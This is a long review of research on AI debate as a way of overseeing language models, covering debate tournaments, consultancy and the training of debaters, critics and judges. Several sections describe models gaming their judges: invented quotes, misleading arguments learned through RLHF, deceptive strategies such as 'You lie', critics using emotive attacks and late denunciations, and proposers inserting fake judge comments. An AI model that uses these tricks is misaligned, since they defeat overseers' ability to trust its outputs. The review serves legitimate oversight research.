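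To compare debaters that never met, the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The ratings predict how often A beats B:

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The researchers fitted the ratings to the observed win rates, with plain Claude 2.1 set at 0. GPT-4-Turbo, choosing each speech from 16 drafts, had a rating of 141 across their model judges. Its expected win rate against a debater rated 0 is 1 / (1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so a debater rated 241 would have the same expected win rate against one rated 100.

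Each debater also has one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings is the advantage of defending the correct answer. When two copies of one model debate, they are equally skilled, so the formula predicts the judge's accuracy from this advantage alone. An advantage of 200 points corresponds to 76% accuracy, about what GPT-4-Turbo achieved as a judge in the main test. A debater that got better at defending right and wrong answers by the same amount would become more persuasive without changing the judge's accuracy.

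### How the researchers varied persuasiveness

The 20 debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, the older Claude 1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most used best-of-N sampling, with 2 to 32 drafts per speech.

In one example of this selection, the debater has to argue that the narrator distrusts Gorb, a man who claims to come from another planet. One draft quotes the narrator's refusal to be cheated and his curt goodbye. Another quotes him calling Gorb an Earthman posing as an alien, but also his remark that he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness. The stand-in judge's confidence was 99.98% for the first draft and 95% for the second. The program compares the natural logarithms of these figures, called log-probabilities, which are −0.00015 and −0.048. It keeps the first draft because its score is closer to zero. The remark about cleverness may have hurt the second draft, since it sounds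 a little like admiration.

Other versions used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic that has read the story writes several short critiques of a draft, a model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. This worked less well than best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques beat plain GPT-4-Turbo in only 50.4% of their debates. Debaters given critiques also admitted more often that their assigned answer was wrong, because the critic sometimes asked for improvements that were impossible when defending a wrong answer.

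### The tournament

Khan and colleagues ran four rounds in which each of the 20 debaters met an opponent of similar standing. This took 40 pairings on 291 questions, compared with the 190 pairings needed to match every debater against every other. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

Every model was more persuasive when it defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions that had not been used to calculate the ratings. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating, so the trend was not specific to the original questions.

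The choice of model affected persuasiveness most, but extra drafts could also make a large difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat its single-draft version 77% of the time.

The trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although weaker judges were worse at telling strong debaters from weak ones. In one pairing, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8 drafts faced GPT-4-Turbo with 32. The weaker debater won 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates.

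The 20 debaters are variants of only four models, two of them from the same family, so they provide weaker evidence than 20 unrelated debaters would. GPT-4-Turbo may differ from GPT-3.5-Turbo in many ways besides persuasiveness that affect the judge's accuracy.

A plausible reason for the trend is that better debaters make fuller use of the story, which usually contains more evidence for the correct answer. A skilled debater defending the wrong answer can choose misleading quotes more carefully, but can't quote a decisive passage if the story has none. Consistent with this, the stand-in judge's confidence scores rose over the three rounds for drafts defending the correct answer and fell for drafts defending the wrong one. That pattern does not fit well with the researchers' suspicion that the wrong side becomes more persuasive as debates get longer.

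### Why persuasive consultants lower accuracy

In consultancy, extra drafts made the judge less accurate. Consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human ratings already argue well for the truth, so choosing among drafts can improve their arguments for falsehoods more. In debate, the gap between the best and worst of 16 drafts was also wider for the debater with the wrong answer, so that side had more to gain from discarding its worst drafts.

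The reversal is also partly arithmetic. Let *c* be how often the judge accepts a correct consultant and *i* how often the judge accepts an incorrect one. Since each kind appears half the time,

consultant's win rate = (c + i) / 2

judge accuracy = 50% + (c − i) / 2

If the judge accepted 80% of correct consultants and 50% of incorrect ones, the consultant's win rate and the judge's accuracy would both be 65%. If extra drafts raised those acceptance rates to 90% and 80%, the win rate would rise to 85% but accuracy would fall to 55%. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 54%, so it accepted correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones.

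When the researchers drew the downward trend line, they added an end point for a consultant who always wins, which leaves the judge 50% accurate. A debate between two copies of a model has no equivalent end point, because one copy has to lose however persuasive they both are. Some of the contrast between the two formats therefore follows from their rules. But the rules don't require accuracy to fall at moderate win rates, since a judge who agrees with the consultant 65% of the time can still be up to 85% accurate.

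### People judging weaker debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker debaters with human judges, using 32 new questions and 519 judgements. The debaters were Claude 2.1 with 4 drafts, which had an Elo rating of 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts, rated −60. People were less accurate with these debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants.

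This supports the trend, but the ratings didn't predict how much people's accuracy would differ between debaters. According to the formula, the Claude debater should beat the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater 69% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts should beat the Claude debater 59% of the time. Yet people were about equally accurate with the GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude debaters, even though that pair had the larger rating gap. The researchers conclude that people and models find different things persuasive.

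It is also unclear whether best-of-N made human judges more accurate, since they did about as well without it in the first experiment. The questions and prompts changed between experiments, which could have hidden a small gain. Human judges' accuracy differed most clearly between stronger and weaker models.

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated the experiment on a small budget as a course project and found that debate could help even when the debaters weren't optimised for persuasiveness.

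### Better arguments or better quotes

Khan and colleagues found that the stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters repeated themselves more and invented more quotes. The researchers counted a quote as invented if it was longer than seven words and resembled nothing in the story. GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were mostly genuine. Claude models quoted more often, but their quotes were shorter. Within each family of models, versions with best-of-N or critique-and-refinement used more verified quotes than the plain version.

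This makes it hard to say what the ratings measure. The judge is prompted to trust only verified quotes, so a debater can gain rating points by copying accurately and choosing longer passages. Those skills would also help the judge, especially since GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw quotes without arguments. The trend may therefore show that judges benefit from debaters who are good at finding evidence, which is less surprising than benefiting from debaters who are good at persuasion.

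A tournament without quotes could show whether accuracy rises with persuasiveness for reasons other than better quoting. The researchers tested debates without quotes only with GPT-4-Turbo at 16 drafts, so they couldn't see whether the trend held.

This ambiguity may not matter for scalable oversight if a debater's evidence can always be checked, but it matters a lot if future debaters have to argue about things for which no program can verify a quote. Their persuasiveness would then depend more on arguments, which made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate.

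### Honesty training and the limits of selection

Honesty training may have made the debaters worse at defending wrong answers, which would explain some of the advantage of arguing for the correct one. It might also explain part of the trend, if the more capable models had learned to be more reluctant to deceive. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not work as well with deceptive models.

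Outright admissions of defeat are less likely to explain why accuracy rose with the number of drafts. The stand-in judge gives these drafts low scores, so best-of-N usually removes them, which helps the wrong side and should make the judge less accurate. Since accuracy rose anyway, something else must have outweighed this effect. Reluctance could still weaken all 16 drafts without any of them admitting defeat. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with models trained only to be helpful.

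The way the researchers chose drafts may also have strengthened the trend. GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates, so the debaters adapted to their judge's preferences. When the researchers used a version of GPT-4 without chat training to select the drafts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. This comparison is rough because they had not recalculated the ratings for the new drafts, but it suggests that developers would need a good model of the human judge to get the full benefit.

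Gains in persuasiveness also levelled off as the number of drafts grew. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts won 50.4% of its debates against the version with 8 drafts and 50.5% against the version with 32. The researchers think the 32 drafts may have been too random because they were generated with a setting that makes wording more varied. That can't explain the near tie between the 8-draft and 16-draft versions, which used the same setting as each other. Training could change a debater far more than choosing among its drafts does, so the tournament covers only a small part of the relevant range of persuasiveness.

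### A weaker trend with Gemini

Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend across a wider range of tasks. They compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. Each debater gave only an opening speech, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings spread evenly across the datasets.

Every debater did better when arguing for correct answers, but this advantage was not clearly larger for more persuasive debaters. On the tasks with a hidden text, it seemed to grow slightly with persuasiveness, and judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. On tasks where the judge could see everything, the debaters differed less in both their persuasiveness and how accurate their judges were. The researchers suggest that judges who cannot see the text depend more on what the debaters tell them. Skill at choosing quotes would also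 matter only when there is a text to quote.

Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini's rating but did not significantly help the judge, which is what would happen if selection helped both sides about equally. The ratings may also be slightly biased. Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they rate text from their own family of models more highly.

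The debates in this study had no rebuttals, so the trend on hidden-text tasks can't depend on stronger debaters being better at answering each other. It could come entirely from better opening speeches.

### The dispute over the title and abstract

The title of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is unqualified, as was the original abstract, where Khan and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". In an online discussion, a commenter who liked the paper called the abstract somewhat overstated and wanted it to specify that the result was for QuALITY and for debaters who know more than otherwise similar judges. A future AI system might also reason better than its judge, and the commenter understood that debate had failed on several other tasks.

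Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, agreed and promised to change the abstract. Valentine confirmed that the team had tried debates without hidden text for a few weeks without getting them to work, but didn't consider this strong evidence against debate. Valentine also said the team had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY, and hoped somebody would repeat the test elsewhere. The abstract in the July 2024 version of the paper says that the main comparison is on QuALITY and that the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters. The abstract on Khan and colleagues' listing page still lacks both qualifications, and the title has not changed.

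Another reader suggested changing "leads" to "led" in the title, because people who work on AI policy might conclude that persuasive AI systems are good for the truth in general. The first commenter thought the title was acceptable, since titles have little room for caveats. The policy concern is reasonable, because a persuasive consultant made judges less accurate in the same paper. Persuasiveness helped only when an equally persuasive opponent argued for the other answer.

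In the same exchange, Valentine described a case in which the trend might fail. The team had used GPT-4 to judge the human debates and consultancies from the 2023 experiments, and it was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies, but the debaters had been writing for human judges. Valentine expected that people who knew their judge was a language model would try strange strategies to exploit its weaknesses, and wouldn't have been surprised if this broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Valentine added that this would not count much against debate, since models are much more vulnerable to such attacks than people are.

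### Evolving strategies for persuasion

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used a method called DebateQD to search automatically for persuasive strategies, which are short instructions added to the debater's prompt. The search began with 35 strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, debaters tested the strategies against each other on QuALITY questions, DebateQD discarded the less successful half of each family, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. As a control, DebateQD kept the worst strategies in one family, inept persuasion. Versions of Qwen 2.5 played the debaters and the judge, and the judge could not see the story.

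After 20 generations, strategies with higher Elo ratings also tended to have higher judge accuracy on new questions. In one run, which used the smallest model and only ten questions, the correlation was 0.892, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation covered all seven families, including strategies that the program had deliberately kept bad. Including these makes a strong correlation more likely, so the result may mostly show that incompetent debaters don't help the judge.

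Unlike the debaters in the 2024 tournament, these debaters had no verified quotes. Their prompt had no instructions about quoting, and the judge's prompt had no labels for verified quotes. Debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy can therefore rise together without a quote checker, although these debaters could still quote the story.

The lack of checking also left more room for deception. In a run with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the search, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive strategies started as instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", and later became instructions to pose as the leading authority on the topic and claim overwhelming support from experts. Reedi and colleagues warn that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone.

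The researchers mainly compared rewarding strategies for winning with rewarding pairs of strategies when the judge found the truth. They measured the gap between accuracy on the questions used in the search and accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap means the strategies worked well only on the questions used to select them. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the smallest and largest question sets.

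| Model size (parameters) | 3 questions, rewarded for winning | 3 questions, rewarded for truth | 100 questions, rewarded for winning | 100 questions, rewarded for truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72 billion | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The largest benefit of rewarding persuasion, about 14 points, comes from a search on three questions. With 100 questions the difference is at most about 3 points, and for the middle-sized model it favours the truth reward. A strategy that had learned nothing would also do equally badly on old and new questions, so a small gap between the two doesn't mean that a strategy is good. Performance on new questions is more relevant than the gap, and the researchers report that the persuasion reward often matched or beat the truth reward there. That is encouraging for questions without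 an answer key, where developers can't use a truth reward.

### Whether models argue better for what they believe

In most experiments, the debater with the correct answer probably also believes it. Its advantage could therefore come from arguing for its own view rather than from being right. If so, a debater that misunderstood the story would argue best for the wrong answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They kept only the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. Each model debated both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed.

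The arguments themselves may not have been better. When GPT-5 compared the arguments a model wrote for both sides, it usually preferred the ones that went against that model's beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may require more elaborate arguments, as it often does for people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

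The judge's own opinions could explain both findings. In simultaneous debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge, chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Language models often have similar opinions about moral questions, so a debater arguing for its own belief would often be defending what the judge already thought, and could win with the weaker argument. The hidden-text setting has an advantage here, because a judge who knows nothing about a story has fewer such opinions.

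Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge had a personality likely to disagree with its belief, then let it choose a side. Models then chose the side against their belief much more often than when they had no information about the judge. A debater trained only to win may likewise adapt to its judge's prejudices, which would raise its win rate without helping the judge find the truth.

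These questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show how belief affects accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues come closer by comparing easy questions with hard ones, on which an early version of the debater would have defended the wrong answer. Judges of debates were about 17 points less accurate on the hard questions. Those questions may also be harder for other reasons, but we would expect such a drop if debaters argue better for what they believe. Since accuracy was still well above chance, the correct side seems to have had some advantage even when the model would have chosen the other answer.

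## Experiments that train models to win debates

The experiments described so far made debaters more persuasive without changing the models themselves. Khan and colleagues chose among drafts, and Reedi and colleagues searched for better prompts. Training is a harder test of debate because it changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Choosing the best of 32 drafts can only find arguments that the model already produces fairly often, while many small training steps can lead it to arguments it would almost never have produced at the start. These might be better evidence from the story or tricks that work on one particular judge.

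### What training can find

Before their main training runs, researchers at New York University found two tricks that each raised the error rate of a GPT-4-Turbo judge by 10 percentage points without adding any evidence. In the first, they had the debater with the wrong answer begin and end its speech by restating the question together with that answer. In the second, they had it end its speech with a line that imitated the judge's own announcement of a winner. Both tricks stopped working once the researchers had trained the judge on people's verdicts, but a debater in training could still discover others.

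In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer two-choice questions from QuALITY and argue for its answers without an opponent. A second model that imitated human verdicts provided the reward. Afterwards, 35 people judged the trained model's arguments on a sample of 250 questions. They could read the story and had three minutes per question.

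Training made people accept the model's answers 6 points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The untrained model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and supported its wrong answers with convincing invented evidence or selective quotes.

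This is close to the test that Roger's open consultancy needed, but the model learned to defend wrong answers better rather than to choose correct ones. It could have learned to choose better, because its accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers instead. It is still unclear whether an opponent would have made the misleading arguments fail.

### Training the judge together with the debaters

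In 2023 a researcher at Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because in earlier attempts the models had failed to engage with their opponents. The judge saw both arguments, with verified quotes labelled, but not the story.

The debaters' rewards came from the raw scores, called logits, that the judge gave the two answers before converting them to probabilities:

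reward for debater A = score of answer A − score of answer B

Debater B's reward was the negative of debater A's. The difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a debater earned 1.39 if the judge gave that debater's answer a probability of 80% and 4.60 if the judge gave it 99%. A debater gained by making the judge more confident in the debater's answer, even in a debate it was already winning. The same model wrote both arguments and learned from both rewards. Neither reward depended on which answer was correct.

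The judge trained at the same time, but on the correct answers. A second judge trained on the same questions and answers without the arguments, to show how much a judge could learn from the questions alone. The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training.

| Judge's training step | With arguments | Without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
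| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The second judge did not improve, so the first must have learned something about evaluating arguments. The arguments added about 6 points to accuracy at the start and 11 at the end. But 67% is a high score for a judge that has not seen any of the story. Some of the stories may have been in Claude 2's training data, or the wording of the questions may have made some answers easy to guess.

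The rise doesn't show whether better debaters help the judge, because each figure in the table is an average over debates from all stages of the debaters' training. The three judges therefore faced the same mix of debaters, and only the judge improved from row to row. The debaters became more persuasive with training, and best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive still. But when a debater faced a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy had no clear relationship to the debater's Elo rating. When the debaters were unequal, the stronger one often won with the wrong answer, although the fully trained judge was less susceptible to this than the untrained one.

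The debaters' use of quotes may explain why their skill made no difference. They could quote as much as they liked, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. The researcher read about 30 debates and thought the choice of evidence had improved, but this impression is a weaker sign of progress than a measured change.

Training a judge on correct answers also requires questions with known answers. To get around this, the researcher proposed training the judge on such questions, freezing it, and then continuing to train the debaters on a new kind of task. That would test whether the judge's skill carries over to questions that nobody can grade.

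### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters but kept the judge fixed, so any rise in accuracy had to come from the debates. The judge was the version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's verdicts. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, which first learned to imitate speeches from 97 debates between people and 335 between GPT-4-Turbo debaters, then practised against themselves.

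To train a model on its practice debates, the researchers needed to find out which of two speeches was better in the same situation. They had one debater write two versions of every speech while its opponent wrote one. This produces two versions of the debate after the opening speeches and four after the closing speeches. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the debater's answer. Each closing speech gets the score of its own debate, and each opening gets the average score of the two debates that began with it. For example, if the judge gives 70% and 60% to the debates that began with the first opening, and 50% and 40% to those that began with the second, the first opening scores 65% and the second scores 45%. One question yields three comparisons for each side, so 1,252 questions yield 7,512. The researchers collected this many in each of two rounds of training.

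The training method is a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one speech beat the other. Arnesen and colleagues also use the size of the difference, which gives a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech:

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

Here C₀ and C₁ are the scores of speeches y₀ and y₁, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The constant γ, set to 7 for debate, controls how strongly a difference in scores affects P. For the two openings above, P = σ(7 × 0.20), or about 80%. If their scores had differed by only 2 points, P would have been 53%, so the model learns little from a near tie. Ordinary DPO would set the target at 100% in both cases.

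The model's current preference is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

The prompt x contains the story, the question, the assigned answer and the debate so far. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y in response, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. Before training the two are equal, so P_θ is 50%. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model must move away from the frozen copy to express a preference. To reach 80% here, it must make the first opening about 16 times more likely relative to the second than it was at the start. Training then minimizes

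loss = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) + αL(y_w)

The first two terms are smallest when P_θ equals P. In the last term, y_w is the higher-scoring speech, and L is a standard loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to write that speech. The last term's weight, α, is only 0.005. The paper has a bare probability in place of L, but this is presumably a notation error, because minimizing that probability would make the better speech less likely.

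These formulas do not use the correct answers. The judge was trained on human verdicts, about 10% of which were wrong, rather than on an answer key.

Training raised the model's win rate against other saved versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions also rose by 4 percentage points, with significant trends on both the easy and the hard questions.

Arnesen and colleagues report a 4-point gain with a p-value below one in a million, but that p-value looks too small. Four points is about 17 questions, and 17 questions counted once each could not produce so low a value even if every changed verdict had been an improvement. The test presumably counted several verdicts per question, and these are not independent. The gain is probably real but less certain than the p-value implies.

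Consultants trained in the same way became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. The judge accepted 36% of the starting consultant's answers and about half of the final consultant's. In a separate experiment with one speech per consultant, accuracy rose slightly with the consultant's skill, but the trend was not significant. Consultancy training therefore showed no reliable benefit, although these results do not rule one out.

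### What the debaters and consultants learned

The final debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model did. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this change varied so much between sessions that it was barely significant. Consultants also became repetitive, and 98% of the material quoted in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that low-effort strategies fail when a debater faces an opponent. A speech that repeats one quote may look adequate alone but weak beside a speech with several quotes. If repetition works equally well for right and wrong answers, a consultant that learns it will win more often without making the judge more accurate.

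What the debaters learned also worked on a judge they had not trained against. The researchers had an untrained GPT-4o judge every saved version of the debaters and consultants. For debaters, the correlation between their win rates with the two judges was 0.98. For consultants it was 0.51, so some of what they learned probably appealed only to the judge they trained against. Both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, so the high correlation doesn't guarantee that the debaters would also convince people.

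Comparing this experiment with the one at Anthropic suggests that quoting matters. At New York University, debaters learned to quote more, and judges became more accurate as the debaters' skill increased. Neither happened at Anthropic. The two experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, but the results fit the earlier finding that judges do better with quotes than with arguments. If quoting explains the gain, training helped because showing the judge more of the hidden text was the easiest way to win.

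The experiment was also a mild test of whether debaters can exploit a judge. Apart from their access to the story, the debaters, which were versions of Llama 3 8B, were much less capable than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. An overseer of advanced AI would be less capable than the debaters. Two rounds of training on about 1,250 questions may also have been too few to find the judge's worst weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues do not rule out that stronger debaters would learn to confuse the judge with long arguments whose flaws an honest opponent cannot briefly point out.

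### Letting the model choose its answer

Both experiments assigned the debaters their answers, so neither could show whether debate training makes a model choose true answers more often. Several projects in 2026 studied this by training a model to propose its own solutions and a critic to attack them. They used mathematics problems and hid nothing from the judge. The projects measured the proposer's accuracy because a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer after training.

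One team, working in the research training programme MATS, trained copies of Qwen3-30B on competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the shorter version of the debate, a proposer gives a solution and a critic replies once. In the longer version, the proposer then answers the critic, and the critic replies again. With this judge, debate made the proposer more accurate than training on the judge's verdicts without a critic did, but less accurate than training on the correct answers did. With a copy of Qwen as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, because that judge could mark the solutions almost perfectly from the start.

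These results come from a single set of runs, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic.

While the proposer improved, the critic learned to exploit the judge. It condemned every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer version, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

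The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway, probably because the training method compared each solution with others for the same problem. If the judge accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward than average.

A critic has an advantage that debaters in the story experiments lack. The critic always argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge can be persuaded to agree every time. When two debaters defend opposite answers, the judge has to choose one, so neither debater gains if both attack equally harshly.

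### A larger experiment at Google DeepMind

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and harder problems, and found a way to restrain the critic. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

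Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak was 74.7%, slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without a critic. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the difference. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall. Some of this stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate.

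Kenton and colleagues set the critic's word limit between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. They admit that their critic fell short of this and often relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. They also worry that a word limit could stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

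When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to 50 words, letting the proposer rebut the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and made the proposer more accurate. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference, as in most of the story experiments.

The critics facing the weakened judge also invented quotes from the solution they were attacking, and the judge believed them. A quote checker like the one in the story experiments could have caught the fabrications.

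### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N sampling to imitate training on coding, logic and formal mathematics problems. This let the group vary separately how strongly it optimized the proposer and the critic to win. On the coding and mathematics problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic prevented this, and choosing the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain.

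Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs in which a critic that did not train alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. The two findings could both be true if a fixed critic works only until the proposer learns to get past it. Choosing among 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of training steps do. Arcadia Alignment also had only 28 questions in its main test, too few to detect a small benefit.

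Training both sides does not guarantee useful debates either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a variant of debate in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. Honest play is theoretically the best strategy in this game, but the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that even if a game rewards honesty at its equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, training may never lead the players there.

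## What happens when the judge can see everything the debaters see

If debate helped in the story experiments mainly by showing the judge parts of the hidden text, it should help less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. If it still makes the judge more accurate, the debaters must be adding something else, such as reasoning the judge could not do alone.

Debate also has a harder baseline to beat, because a judge who answers alone has now seen everything the debaters have seen. This baseline is like the full-text ceiling in the story experiments, which debate did not beat. GPT-4-Turbo scored 76% with debates and 92.5% with the stories themselves.

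Experiments without a hidden text differ in other ways too. The questions are about subjects like algebra or law rather than a fictional story, so a judge may already know the answer and ignore the debaters. A dishonest debater has no long story to pick misleading quotes from. Judges also have less room to improve, since one who starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 points, compared with 52 for one who starts at 48%.

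A controlled comparison would keep the questions, judges and debaters the same and change only what the judge can see. Kenton and colleagues came close with the science questions in GPQA, which they used with and without an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read. But the explanation included the answer, so the debaters knew more in one version than in the other.

### Tests of knowledge and reasoning in 2024

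In one of Khan and colleagues' unsuccessful tests with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-4 played both the debaters and the judge on ten benchmarks. It was less accurate with debate than when answering alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The comparison was demanding because the score for answering alone came from whichever of several ordinary prompting methods worked best on each benchmark.

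GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all ten, so the researchers also tried GPQA, where it scored below 40% on the original multiple-choice questions. But on GPQA the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case. The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude 2, judge debates between copies of GPT-4. This did not improve Claude 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and they suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments.

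Dishonest debaters also conceded more often on such questions than on questions about stories. That should have helped the judge, so it can't explain why debate failed.

Kenton and colleagues ran a larger test with five text-only tasks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, school mathematics and logic puzzles. Gemini Pro 1.5 again played the debaters. Debate beat consultancy but compared much less favourably with a judge answering alone.

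| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit from the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. They conclude that debate gave a small benefit or none. The small benefit is doubtful, because with four judges, one result at p = 0.037 could easily be luck.

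A sixth task used university-level questions with images, which both the debaters and the judge could see. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so it was the only judge. It did significantly worse with consultancy than with debate, but its performance with debate did not differ significantly from its performance when answering alone (p = 0.11).

When no text was hidden from the judge, debate still did better than consultancy, but its advantage over giving the judge no help mostly disappeared. Debate beat consultancy partly because consultancy is a weak baseline. If a judge could have answered correctly alone, debate can come out ahead just by reducing the judge's accuracy less than consultancy does.

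When the model could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions and 71% of the image questions. In this setup, the best judge was about equally accurate with debate and consultancy, and weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy. But as on the hidden-text tasks, judges caught far more of the model's mistakes when an opponent argued against its answer.

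### Training the judge to use debates

Untrained judges may be bad at using debates. George and colleagues tested this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answers per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong answer to set against the right one, and two copies of GPT-4o then debated for three turns.

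The researchers trained each judge on 500 debates, along with the correct answers. They also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates, so that practice with the questions could not explain a difference between the two kinds of judge. They tested both kinds on 1,000 new questions.

| Judge | Blind judge | With debate | With debate, best of four arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
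| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.00% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

A blind GPT-4o judge scored 79.8%. The best debates raised GPT-3.5's score from 69.2% to 75.2%, closing about 57% of its gap with GPT-4o. They closed nearly all of the gap for GPT-4o mini.

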